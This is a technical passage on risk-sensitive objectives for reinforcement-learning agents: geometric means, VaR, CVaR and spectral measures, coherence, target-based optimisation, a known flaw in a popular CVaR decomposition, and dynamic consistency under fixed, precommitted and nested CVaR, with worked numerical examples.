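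Scores above 1 let the agent gamble. Suppose each round doubles or halves the product with equal chances, and the agent can stop whenever it likes. Each round leaves the expected logarithm of the product unchanged, but the agent can keep going until the product reaches 1,024, or any other target, and then stop. Baier and colleagues prove that in such a process the agent will almost surely reach its target eventually, so the best possible mean is infinite. The agent must remember its current product to do this, whereas product objectives normally need no memory. With a deadline of 100 rounds, its chance of reaching 1,024 is only 32 per cent.

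### The geometric mean as a repair

The geometric mean takes the $n$-th root of the product of $n$ scores, which removes the automatic penalty for length. Zheng shows that deleting a step raises a run's geometric mean only if the step scored below that mean. The first two rows below come from Zheng's worked example, and every row holds the other scores fixed.

| Run | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
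|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.454 | 0.821 | 0.7 |
| Without the 0.7 | 0.648 | 0.865 | 0.8 |
| Without one 0.9 | 0.504 | 0.796 | 0.7 |
| With seven extra steps at 0.95 | 0.317 | 0.901 | 0.7 |

Unlike the product, the geometric mean does not rise when an agent deletes a good step, and it rises much less than the product when the agent deletes the weak one. But an agent can hide a weak step by adding easy ones, as it can under the ordinary mean. Adding seven easy steps raises the geometric mean from 0.821 to 0.901, while it lowers the product and leaves the minimum unchanged.

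The geometric mean also doesn't give the probability that every step is sound, which is what made the product attractive. A run of 100 steps at 0.99 has a geometric mean of 0.99, the same as a single step at 0.99, although the chance that all 100 steps are sound is only 0.37. This may be acceptable when choosing between a long and a short proof, but it makes the geometric mean a poor way to express a rule that something must never happen, because the chance of a violation grows with every step while the score stays the same.

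A single zero makes the geometric mean 0, but many programs replace zeros with a small positive floor, and the choice of floor can change which run scores higher. Nine perfect steps and one failure have a geometric mean of 0.63 with a floor of 0.01, but 0.25 with a floor of one in a million. Ten steps at 0.6 have a geometric mean of 0.6, so they score lower than the run with the failure under the first floor and higher under the second.

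Using the geometric mean works better against gambling. If every run lasts 100 years, the plant population has an average geometric mean of 0.99, so an agent would choose the steady population, whose geometric mean is 1.01. If the length of a run can vary, however, the agent must keep track of its average so far, because the value of another step depends on it.

An agent scored by the geometric mean can still stop early, after its best step. A format guard like the one Fan and colleagues used with the minimum would prevent this, but the agent could still leave out the disclosure or the checking step unless the guard required them.

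## CVaR and other measures of tail risk

The mean size of the plant population depended almost entirely on a few runs with enormous populations, so it was a poor guide to the other runs. A mean can also hide rare disasters among many good runs. Banks, insurers and engineers therefore use measures of tail risk, which depend only or mainly on the worst results. These measures replace the mean as the operator that combines runs.

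### Measuring the bad end

Suppose policy P returns 10 in 95 of 100 runs and 0 in the other five, while policy Q always returns 7. The middle column shows P with returns of −100 instead of 0 in its five bad runs.

| Measure | P, bad runs at 0 | P, bad runs at −100 | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | **9.5** | 4.5 | 7 |
| 10% value at risk | **10** | **10** | 7 |
| 10% CVaR | 5 | −45 | **7** |
| Half mean, half 10% CVaR | **7.25** | −20.25 | 7 |
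| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | **9.0** | −53.0 | 7 |

(Bold marks each version of P that beats Q, and Q where it beats both.)

Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, define it as

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \sup\{z : \Pr(Z < z) \le \alpha\},$$

the highest figure that no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of runs fall below. Only 5 per cent of P's runs fall below 10, so its 10 per cent VaR is 10, however bad those runs are. Even the mean ranks Q first once the bad runs cost 100, but VaR still ranks P first.

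Some papers define VaR with a slightly different quantile, which can change its value. At a level of exactly 5 per cent, for example, P's VaR is 10 under the definition above and 0 under the other. Hau and colleagues corrected an earlier planning method that used ≤ in a constraint where the lower quantile needs <.

CVaR averages the results in the tail. P's worst ten runs are its five bad ones and five good ones, which average 5 in the first version and −45 in the second. CVaR is also the lowest mean an adversary could give P by multiplying the probability of any result by up to $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 10 per cent, the adversary can raise the share of bad runs from 5 to 50 per cent, which makes the mean in the second version 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. A designer who trusts the list of possible results but not their exact probabilities may like this property.

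Spectral risk measures give every quantile a weight:

$$\mathrm{SRM}_\phi(Z) = \int_0^1 q_u(Z)\,\phi(u)\,du .$$

The weights $\phi(u)$ add up to 1 and never rise as results improve. Equal weights give the mean, and a weight of $1/\alpha$ on the worst fraction $\alpha$ and 0 elsewhere gives CVaR. Every spectral measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. The fourth row of the table is an example, in which P beats Q until the weight on CVaR exceeds 0.56.

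Mean-variance, the last row, subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, so it penalises returns above the mean as much as returns below it. Suppose policy Q⁺ returns 7 in 90 runs and 27 in the other ten. It never does worse than Q, but its mean is 9 and its variance is 36, so it scores 5.4, while Q scores 7. An agent trained on this objective would choose Q and give up the chance of an extra 20. The Sharpe ratio has the same fault.

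### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have. For results where higher is better, a measure $\rho$ is coherent if it satisfies:

- **Monotonicity:** if $X$ is at least as high as $Y$ whatever happens, then $\rho(X) \ge \rho(Y)$.
- **Translation invariance:** adding a certain amount $a$ to every result adds $a$ to $\rho$.
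- **Positive homogeneity:** multiplying every result by a positive number multiplies $\rho$ by the same number.
- **Superadditivity:** $\rho(X + Y) \ge \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$, so pooling two risks never makes them look worse than they do apart.

Finance papers often measure losses instead of gains, which reverses the last inequality and turns its name into "subadditivity".

| Measure | Monotonicity | Translation | Homogeneity | Superadditivity |
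|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| VaR | yes | yes | yes | **no** |
| CVaR and other spectral measures | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation | **no** | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean minus a multiple of the variance | **no** | yes | **no** | **no** |

VaR's failure can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a loan gains 5, or loses 100 with probability 4 per cent. Its 5 per cent VaR is 5, because a default is too rare to affect it. Doubling the loan raises VaR to 10. With two independent loans instead, the chance of at least one default is 7.8 per cent, so VaR drops to −95. VaR therefore favours putting everything into one loan. CVaR is −158 for the doubled loan and −98 for the two separate loans, so it favours spreading the money.

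Coherence alone is not a strong reason to choose a risk measure, since the mean is coherent and ignores risk altogether. The homogeneity requirement is also debatable, because a loss twice as large can be more than twice as bad if it bankrupts the lender.

### Optimising CVaR with a target

An agent can't maximise CVaR by working backwards through the states in the ordinary way, because whether a run belongs to the worst tenth depends on how all the other runs turn out. Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel point out in *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming* that tail criteria make the best action in one state depend on the chance of reaching other states. This also means that a CVaR plan can stop looking best partway through.

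A formula due to Rockafellar and Uryasev gets around the difficulty by introducing a target $b$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_b \Big\{ b - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b - Z,\ 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

The expectation in the formula is the average shortfall below the target. For the first version of P at 10 per cent, a target of 7 has an average shortfall of 0.05 × 7 = 0.35. Dividing this by 0.1 gives 3.5, so the formula gives 7 − 3.5 = 3.5. A target of 10 gives 10 − 5 = 5, and a target of 12 gives 12 − 25 = −13 because the good runs also fall short. The target that gives the highest value, here 10, is the VaR, and that highest value, here 5, is the CVaR.

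The agent has to choose both a policy and a target, and can choose them in either order. It can therefore fix a target, find the policy with the smallest average shortfall, and repeat this for other targets. For a fixed target, this is an ordinary decision problem in which the agent also keeps track of its total so far. Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011), used this reduction for runs of finite and infinite length and gave conditions under which an optimal policy exists. "Average value at risk" is another name for CVaR.

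Suppose a stallholder earns 0 or 6 in the morning, with equal chances. In the afternoon she can take a certain 2 or an even gamble between 0 and 5. She has four policies:

| After earning 0 | After earning 6 | 25% CVaR | 50% CVaR | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 2 | Certain 2 | **2** | 2 | 5.00 |
| Certain 2 | Gamble | **2** | 2 | 5.25 |
| Gamble | Certain 2 | 0 | **2.5** | 5.25 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 0 | **2.5** | **5.50** |

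To maximise the 25 per cent CVaR, she could first try a target of 5. Gambling after a bad morning then gives the smallest average shortfall, and the formula gives 0. With a target of 2, she takes the certain 2 after a bad morning and never falls short, so the formula gives 2. No other target gives a higher value. After a good morning she has already passed the target, so her afternoon choice does not affect the shortfall.

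At 50 per cent, the bad mornings make up the whole tail. CVaR only averages within the tail, so she should now gamble after a bad morning, because gambling averages 2.5 rather than 2. An agent that maximises CVaR can therefore take more risk when it is behind. A spectral measure that gives extra weight to the lowest results makes this less likely.

With discounting, the agent needs to remember only the remaining target, $(b - s)/c$, where $b$ is the original target, $s$ is the discounted total so far and $c$ is the discount on the next score. But this number can take any value in a range, even if the environment has only a few states. Many researchers considered this too computationally demanding and looked for something else for the agent to remember.

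### A popular decomposition that can miss the optimum

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed keeping the current risk level in the state instead of the total. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) illustrates how the risk level changes during a run with an example in which the run goes to state A with probability 0.6 and to state B with probability 0.4. From A, the result is 5 with probability 0.5, 8 with probability 0.3 or 9 with probability 0.2. From B, it is 6 with probability 0.4, 7 with probability 0.3 or 10 with probability 0.3.

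The worst 40 per cent of all runs consists of the 30 per cent that end with 5 and another 10 per cent that end with 6. That is the worst half of the runs through A and the worst quarter of the runs through B. So a level of 40 per cent at the start becomes 50 per cent in A and 25 per cent in B. The CVaR is (0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 6)/0.4 = 5.25. In general,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\xi} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\xi(s')\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\xi(s')}(Z \mid s'),$$

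where the multipliers $\xi$ lie between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and average 1. They are the adversary's changes to the probabilities, made one step at a time. Here they are 1.25 for A and 0.625 for B.

This formula is correct for a fixed policy. Chow and colleagues also used it to find the best policy, by choosing the best action separately for every state and risk level. Risk levels always lie between 0 and 1, so a program can divide that range into a manageable number of steps. A single calculation also seemed to give the best policy for every starting risk level. Many later methods adopted the idea, including one for planning the motion of automated vehicles.

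Hau and colleagues found a one-step counterexample. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 always gives 10. In state 1, the agent can take a certain 0 or a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The objective is the 50 per cent CVaR. The table gives the value of each policy for different shares of the tail that the adversary could take from state 1.

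| Share of the tail from state 1 | Gamble | Certain 0 | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | **−14** | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | **4** |
| 1.0 | 40 | **0** | 40 |

Bold marks the lowest value in each column, over all possible shares. A policy's true CVaR is the lowest value in its column, so it is −14 for the gamble and 0 for the certain 0. The best possible CVaR is 0. Chow and colleagues' method first picks the better action for each share and then takes the lowest value, which gives 4. In effect, the agent chooses its action after learning which runs are in the tail, which no policy can do. Dividing the risk level more finely doesn't fix this.

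The two actions tie at the share the method settles on, so the method can return the gamble and report its CVaR as 4, when the true value is −14.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes*, explain the error more generally. They prove that the reported value is never below the true CVaR, so any error makes a policy look safer than it is. The two values are equal only if the risk levels that produce the true tail also lead the policy to the actions it took there. In the counterexample, suppose the policy takes the certain 0 at risk levels up to 0.6 and gambles above that. At the start, the calculation assigns it a risk level of 0.6, so it takes the 0. Its true tail then consists entirely of runs through state 1, which corresponds to a risk level of 1, at which the policy would have gambled instead.

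Godbout and Durand also show that no repair can produce a single policy that works for all starting risk levels. In another of Hau and colleagues' examples, an agent that starts at a risk level of 25, 50 or 75 per cent reaches the same state with a risk level of 50 per cent. The best action there is different in each case, so no policy that observes only the state and the current risk level can choose correctly in all three. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each starting risk level that matters.

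Methods that track the accumulated total don't have this problem. VaR also has a correct decomposition by risk level, because its formula maximises over the levels, and swapping the order of two maximisations doesn't change the answer. Hau and colleagues show that a similar method for entropic value at risk, which is, like CVaR, a coherent measure, has a more serious flaw than the one for CVaR, because it can give the wrong value even for a fixed policy.

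### Learning methods and their results

Distributional reinforcement learning, like Tang and colleagues' method for random environments, predicts a distribution of future results. Some early versions applied CVaR to these predictions separately at each step, without tracking the total. Moghimi and Ku avoid this with QR-SRM, which replaces the single target with a curve that bends at each quantile that matters. The method alternates between finding the best policy for the current curve and updating the curve from that policy's results. Moghimi and Ku prove that if each round finds the best policy for its curve, the objective never falls from one round to the next. But the method may not reach the best policy overall, because searching all possible curves would take too much computation.

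They tested QR-SRM on trading an asset whose price tends to return to its average:

| Training objective | Mean | 50% CVaR | 20% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (standard method, QR-DQN) | **1.40 ± 0.09** | −0.24 ± 0.17 | −1.76 ± 0.27 |
| 50% CVaR | 0.78 ± 0.02 | **0.27 ± 0.03** | −0.44 ± 0.05 |
| 50% CVaR, applied afresh at each step | 0.82 ± 0.17 | 0.14 ± 0.04 | −0.36 ± 0.09 |
| 20% CVaR | 0.56 ± 0.08 | 0.21 ± 0.03 | −0.21 ± 0.04 |
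| 20% CVaR, applied afresh at each step | 0.40 ± 0.04 | 0.04 ± 0.01 | **−0.17 ± 0.03** |
| Half mean, half 20% CVaR | 1.11 ± 0.08 | 0.26 ± 0.04 | −0.68 ± 0.19 |

The tail objectives improved the tail but roughly halved the mean. Applying CVaR afresh at each step was clearly worse at 50 per cent, though slightly better on its own measure at 20 per cent. The mixed objective gave the most attractive results. The agent trained on it had almost the same 50 per cent CVaR as the agent trained on that measure alone, and its mean was 42 per cent higher.

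Results on a lunar lander in wind were less orderly. The agent that QR-SRM trained on the mean had a 20 per cent CVaR of −8.1, which was better than the −13.5 for the agent trained on the 20 per cent CVaR. The agent trained on the mixed objective did best, at −2.9. These figures varied by 15 to 21 points between training runs, so the ranking could be due to chance. But they show that training on a tail measure doesn't guarantee better results on that measure.

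One reason is that a tail objective discards most of the agent's experience. A policy-gradient method runs the current policy many times and makes the actions from better runs more likely. For the 5 per cent CVaR, it learns from only the worst five runs in every hundred. Suppose an agent has just discovered how to land and succeeds in 5 of 100 runs. The worst five runs are all crashes, so the successes don't affect the update, and if those crashes all score the same, the agent learns nothing.

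Greenberg and colleagues named this problem "blindness to success" in 2022. Their remedy is to begin training on all the runs and gradually narrow the tail, so that the agent learns to succeed before it learns to avoid risk. They also sample difficult conditions more often than they normally occur, so that more of the runs are useful for training. Moghimi and Ku's mixed objective is a simpler remedy, because its mean term gives every successful run some weight.

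Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, extend the target method to other forms of discounting. They cover a family of objectives called optimised certainty equivalents:

$$\mathrm{OCE}_f(Z) = \max_{c}\big\{ -c + \mathbb{E}[f(c + Z)] \big\}.$$

Setting $f(x) = \min(x, 0)/\alpha$ gives the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, with $-c$ as the target. Other choices of $f$ give mean-variance or a mixture of the mean and CVaR. For runs of a known length, the method is exact if the agent's predictions are exact and it tries every starting value of $c$. Otherwise, its loss is at most

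$$2L\sum_t d_t\,\varepsilon_t + \frac{(1+L)\,\delta}{2},$$

where $d_t$ is the discount at step $t$, $\varepsilon_t$ the prediction error there, $\delta$ the gap between the values of $c$ it tries and $L$ the steepness of $f$. For CVaR, $L$ is $1/\alpha$. At 5 per cent that is 20, so a gap of 0.1 can by itself cost up to 1.05, and prediction errors count up to 40 times over. The guarantee weakens as the tail narrows, just where a cautious designer would want it most.

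If a run never ends, the agent has to approximate by planning with its full attitude to risk up to some horizon and maximising the mean after that. This loses little if later scores are heavily discounted, because the remaining risk is small too. The bound on the loss applies to an exponential risk measure and shrinks with the square of the discount at the horizon. The proof doesn't extend to pure CVaR, which isn't smooth enough.

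In a simulated investment problem, risk-averse agents chose safer portfolios and usually saved for only one of two goals, typically the earlier one. The paper also reports better scores on 39 of 50 Atari games, with a median improvement of 18 per cent over an older method for the same kind of discounting. Those scores are mean returns, so they are evidence about how the method treats time, not about tail risk.

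### Rarely, but not never

Tail measures can state the norm "rarely end in catastrophe". Suppose a ferry crossing scores 0 if the ship sinks and 1 otherwise, and let $p$ be the chance of sinking. The VaR at level $\alpha$ is 1 if $p$ is at most $\alpha$ and 0 if it is higher, so it states a limit on the probability directly. CVaR is graded:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max\big(0,\ 1 - p/\alpha\big).$$

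At a level of ten per million, the CVaR is 0.9 for the safe route, which has one sinking per million crossings, and 0.7 for the fast route, which has three. A limit of two sinkings per million corresponds to a minimum CVaR of 0.8. But the CVaR is 0 for every route with more than ten sinkings per million, so a company at 50 per million could halve its risk without improving its CVaR.

CVaR takes the size of losses in the tail into account, so a floor on CVaR is stricter than the same floor on VaR. If the 10 per cent CVaR is at least 5, the worst 10 per cent of runs must average at least 5. Fewer than 10 per cent of runs can then end below 5, and any that do must be offset by runs above 5 within the worst 10 per cent.

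A CVaR objective at any level above zero doesn't forbid bad outcomes outright. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, notes that the best risk-sensitive policy may accept a small chance of a bad outcome if it does better in most cases. Suppose policy R returns −100 in one run out of 100 and 20 in the rest, while policy Q always returns 7. At the 10% level, R's CVaR is the average of its worst ten runs, (−100 + 9 × 20)/10 = 8, so R beats Q because the nine good runs in the tail offset the catastrophe. One repair is to cap every return at 7 before taking the CVaR, which lowers R's score to −3.7 and leaves Q's at 7.

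Adding up the step scores can also hide harm before CVaR is applied. Suppose a van earns 1 for each parcel and loses 100 for injuring someone. A day with 250 parcels and an injury totals 150, more than a day with 120 parcels and no injury, so the worst tenth of days could contain no injuries. A sum also treats one injury the same as 100 late parcels that lose 1 each. Taking the CVaR of each day's minimum step score puts the injury days in the tail, as it did with policy X's A runs in the first comparison of operators.

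### Moving losses out of sight

VaR is easy to game because it ignores the size of losses beyond the quantile. Suppose a trader who always earns 7 also starts selling insurance. She receives a premium of 1 and has a 4 per cent chance of having to pay 500. Her 5 per cent VaR rises from 7 to 8, even though her mean earnings fall from 7 to −12 and her 5 per cent CVaR falls from 7 to −392.

In 2001, the economists Basak and Shapiro showed that an investor under a VaR limit may insure against moderately bad outcomes and leave the worst ones uninsured, even if she intends no deception and is only doing the best she can within the limit. When the worst outcomes occur, she loses more than an investor with no limit. Basak and Shapiro proposed limiting the expected size of losses instead, which is close to what CVaR does.

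CVaR fixes that problem, but it gives an agent no reason to do well in runs that are certain to finish above the tail. The stallholder's first two policies have the same 25 per cent CVaR, although one has a higher mean. She could also close the stall for the afternoon after a good morning, and her CVaR would still be 2. Rigter's thesis deals with this by choosing the policy with the highest mean from among those with the best CVaR. Adding the mean to the objective with a small weight has a similar effect and makes training easier, but a large enough gain elsewhere can then outweigh a slightly worse tail.

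### Tails estimated from few runs

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores favours overestimates, as with the courier's deliveries, and estimates of a tail are especially noisy because it contains few runs. The version of P that returns −100 in 5 per cent of runs has a $0.95^{20}$, or 36 per cent, chance of showing no bad run in a test of 20. If that happens, its estimated 10 per cent CVaR is 10 instead of −45, and it scores higher than Q. If the designer tests ten policies like P, the chance that at least one shows no bad run is 99 per cent. A second test of the winner helps only if it includes enough runs to reveal rare failures, and on the safe ferry route an inspector would have to watch about a million crossings to see even one sinking.

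Simulation makes it practical to collect more runs, but the tail then depends on the simulator. Rigter distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in a known environment, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the environment. CVaR in a single simulator covers only aleatoric uncertainty. He proposes taking the CVaR over many possible environments, weighted by plausibility, so that the tail includes runs in which the designer's best guess about the environment was wrong.

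CVaR taken over a list of simulated environments accounts only for the environments on that list. It allows for a probability that is too low by a factor of up to $1/\alpha$, but a hazard that every simulator leaves out has a probability of zero, which stays zero however small $\alpha$ is.

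## Dynamic consistency and whether the agent keeps to its plan

An agent that plans by a measure of tail risk can come to prefer a different plan partway through a run, even if nothing unforeseen happens. Dynamic consistency rules this out by requiring that the plan that looks best at the start still looks best at every later point it can lead to.

A related property concerns evaluations of risk, whether or not anyone has a choice to make. Coache and Jaimungal (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, define it for costs, and Yu and Shen (2023), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures*, for rewards. Let $\rho_t$ be the value that a measure gives at step $t$ to the scores still to come. For two streams of scores $Z$ and $W$ that are identical from step $l$ until step $k$,

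$$\rho_k(Z_k, Z_{k+1}, \dots) \ge \rho_k(W_k, W_{k+1}, \dots) \quad\text{implies}\quad \rho_l(Z_l, \dots) \ge \rho_l(W_l, \dots).$$

The first inequality has to hold whatever has happened by step $k$. If $Z$ is certain to look at least as good as $W$ tomorrow, it can't look worse today.

*Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2012) gives an example that breaks this rule. Suppose a bet costs 100 if two tosses of a coin differ. The gambler knows only that the coin lands heads either 40 or 60 per cent of the time, and she judges every bet by the higher of the two expected costs. Before the first toss, the expected cost is 48 in both cases, so she prefers the bet to a certain cost of 50. After the first toss, whichever side came up, the higher expected cost is 60, so she prefers the certain cost. She knows before the first toss that her preference will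 change.

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, note that inconsistent evaluations can lead to inconsistent choices. An agent can avoid this by carrying out its original plan even if a later evaluation favours a different one.

### Why an average over runs is consistent

Any objective that averages a fixed function of the whole run is dynamically consistent. Suppose chance sends the run into branch $b$ with probability $p_b$. The average of any function $f$ then splits into one term per branch:

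$$\mathbb{E}[f] = \sum_b p_b\, \mathbb{E}[f \mid b].$$

The agent's actions in one branch affect only that branch's term in the overall average, so a change that raises the average calculated from within the branch also raises the average calculated at the start. This holds for the expected sum, minimum, maximum and product, and for the probability of passing a test.

The agent must still judge the rest of the run by its effect on $f$ over the whole run, which usually requires a running memory of earlier scores. In the two-step example of Nägele and colleagues, the safe action is better after a first score of −1, but an agent that forgot that score would take the risky one.

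An agent can keep to its plan even when the plan is a bad one. If it maximises its minimum reward, then after a bad step, later rewards don't affect its objective unless they are even lower. Its original plan can therefore allow it to be careless about any reward above that level.

### A reversal under CVaR

Under CVaR, the results in one branch can change which runs in another branch count toward the objective. Suppose the objective is CVaR at level 3/4, and a run has equal chances of ending with a result of 0 or reaching a state X. In X, the agent can choose a certain 5 or a gamble with equal chances of 4 and 10.

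| When the agent evaluates | Certain 5 | Gamble on 4 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | **1.67** | 1.33 |
| On reaching X | 5 | **6** |

At the start, the worst three-quarters of runs are all the runs that end in 0 and the worse half of the runs through X. If the agent gambles in X, every run in that worse half scores 4, so the 10s don't count and the CVaR is (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 4)/0.75 = 1.33. If it takes the certain 5, the CVaR is 1.67. Once the agent is in X, it can no longer score 0. The worst three-quarters of the remaining runs now include half of the 10s, so the gamble's CVaR is (0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 10)/0.75 = 6, which is higher than the certain 5.

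The better choice in X depends on a branch that didn't happen. If that branch had led to 20 instead of 0, the gamble would have been the better plan at the start (11.33 versus 10), even though nothing in X would have changed.

The reversal happens because the agent changes its target in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. At the start, the best target is 5. With the target fixed, the agent minimises the shortfall averaged over runs, and this objective is consistent because it is an average. In X, the certain 5 has no shortfall and the gamble has an average shortfall of 0.5, so an agent that keeps the target of 5 takes the certain 5, as planned. The agent abandons the plan if it chooses a new target in X, where 10 gives the highest value.

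Value at risk, mean-variance and the Sharpe ratio can also cause reversals, because none of them is the average of a fixed function of a single run.

### Fixed, precommitted and nested CVaR

Gagne and Dayan compare three ways for an agent to apply CVaR over time. Fixed CVaR starts afresh in every state, with the same level and the whole distribution of future results. Precommitted CVaR judges everything from the start and adjusts the level along the way so that later choices fit the original plan. Nested CVaR works backwards, applying the measure at each step to the risk values of the possible next states. The three agents behave differently in the example:

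| Version | Value at the start | Choice in X | CVaR of what it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.67 | Gamble | 1.33 |
| Precommitted | 1.67 | Certain 5 | 1.67 |
| Nested | 2 | Gamble | 1.33 |

The fixed agent plans to take the 5 but gambles on reaching X. The precommitted agent lowers its level from 3/4 to 1/2 at X, because only half of the runs through X were in the original tail. At that level the gamble is worth 4, so the agent takes the 5. The nested agent values X at 6 from the outset, so it always intends to gamble. It values the initial even chance of 0 or 6 at 0.25 × 6/0.75 = 2.

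The fixed agent became bolder than its plan after good luck, but it can also become more timid after bad luck. In an example from Gagne and Dayan, an action gives 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a state B. In B the agent can take a certain 0 or a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. At a level of 10 per cent, the plan to gamble in B has a CVaR of 0.7 at the start, against 0 for the plan to take the certain result. Once in B, a fixed agent calculates a CVaR of −2 for the gamble, so it takes the certain 0 instead. The worst 10 per cent of outcomes, as seen from the start, all lie in B, so the precommitted agent raises its level there from 10 to 100 per cent, which means it maximises the mean and keeps to the gamble.

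Their simulations show the same pattern over longer runs. In one grid, the agent starts in the top left corner. Leaving on the right scores 3, leaving on the left counts as quitting and scores −2, and falling off the bottom into lava scores −15. Any move can slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often as moves to the left. With a level of 0.18, the three agents behaved as follows:

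- The precommitted agent headed for the goal from every square, even next to the lava. An agent that began in the bottom row with the same level would have turned back.
- The fixed agent set out for the goal but turned back to quit if it slipped into the second or third row.
- The nested agent quit at once.

At much higher or lower levels, the three agents behaved more alike, either quitting from the start or pursuing the goal from every square.

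*Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) uses a second grid, where the agent has to get from the bottom left corner to a goal on the right, with lava along the bottom row between them. The nested agent climbed straight to the top before crossing. The precommitted agent took a riskier route at first and kept further from the lava near the end, because each escape lowered its level, as reaching X did above. The fixed agent was less cautious than the nested one and didn't become more cautious as it went.

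Gagne and Dayan used the method of Chow and colleagues for the precommitted agent in the first grid. Hau and colleagues later showed that this method can fail to find the best policy. The agent's route still illustrates precommitment, but it may not have the highest CVaR.

### What nesting does to caution

Nesting restores consistency because each one-step measure is monotone, so raising the value of a next state can't lower the value of the present one. According to Iancu and colleagues, a central theorem in this field establishes the converse, that every dynamic risk measure with consistent evaluations is a chain of one-step measures, which may differ from step to step.

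The disadvantage is that the agent applies its caution again at every step. Suppose a prize of 1 waits at the end of a path, and at each step the run ends with nothing with probability 5 per cent. At a level of 10 per cent, those 5 per cent fill half of the tail, so nested CVaR treats every step as if the run ended half the time. In general, a hazard $h$ per step and a level $\alpha$ above $h$ have the same effect as a discount factor of

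$$\gamma' = 1 - \frac{h}{\alpha}.$$

Here it is 0.5. A risk-neutral agent would have a factor of 0.95.

| Steps to the prize | Mean | CVaR applied once | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.001 |

Nested CVaR gives almost no value to a prize ten steps away that the agent has a 60 per cent chance of reaching. CVaR applied once gives it even less, because the chance of failure accumulates over the ten steps until failures make up the whole tail.

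When scores are added across stages, nested CVaR can be far more cautious than the CVaR of the total. Gagne and Dayan consider four stages that each give 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. At a level of 10 per cent, the CVaR of the total is 0.88, since four losses in a row are very rare. Under nested CVaR, each stage is worth −1 and the total is worth −4, a result with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Adding more of these stages raises the CVaR of the total and lowers the nested CVaR.

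They also add a remote disaster to their example with state B. Any action there now has a 10 per cent chance of leading, through two further chances of 10 per cent, to a result of −5. The probability of this result from the start is one in 10,000. But each 10 per cent chance fills the whole tail at its own step, so the nested agent values the first action at −5. It therefore prefers a certain loss of 4 to an action that gives 2 nine times out of ten. CVaR applied once values that action at about 0, even if the agent plays safe in B.

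Iancu and colleagues prove that nesting the same measure, including CVaR, can either overstate or understate risk. Taking the worst case at the last stage and CVaR before it gives a consistent measure that never makes a plan look safer than CVaR does. In the first example, this measure gives 1.67 for the certain 5 and 1.33 for the gamble, so the agent sticks to the 5. Using the mean at one stage and CVaR at the other, in either order, never makes a plan look riskier than CVaR does.

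At each step, Yu and Shen apply a mixture of the mean and CVaR only to the next score, then average over everything that could come before. This avoids much of the compounding. Their measure is consistent, and a standard deep-learning algorithm can optimise it if the agent also chooses a target one step ahead. With CVaR alone as the one-step measure, the prize ten steps away is worth $0.95^9 \times 0.5 = 0.32$, instead of 0.001. But gains at one stage still can't offset losses at another, so the four stages are still worth −4.

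### Which measures need no memory

An agent that remembers its total so far can optimise CVaR by the target method of Bäuerle and Ott. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, ask which measures an agent can optimise exactly without that memory, by working backwards and choosing the best action in each state at each step. They prove that any such measure must have two properties:

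- **Independence:** the axiom that the ferry company's limit on risk violated, by which mixing two distributions equally with a third doesn't reverse their order.
- **Translation:** if one distribution is better than another, it doesn't become worse when the same amount is added to every result.

Independence is needed because the agent chooses in each state without considering the other branches. CVaR violates independence in the first example because it ranks the gamble above the certain 5 in X, but below it once each is mixed equally with a result of 0.

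The translation condition is needed because the agent ignores what it has already earned. The square-root utility from the discussion of the discounted sum fails this condition. It favours a certain 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing. But if 100 has already been earned and is included in the total, it favours the gamble, because the average of $\sqrt{111}$ and $\sqrt{100}$ is 10.27, while $\sqrt{105}$ is 10.25.

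By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a continuous measure that satisfies independence ranks distributions by the average of some utility function. Adding the translation property leaves only the mean and the exponential utilities:

$$U_\beta(Z) = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta Z}\big].$$

A positive $\beta$ makes the agent cautious and a negative one makes it seek risk. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the measure approaches the mean. In finance, it is called the entropic risk measure, up to a change of sign.

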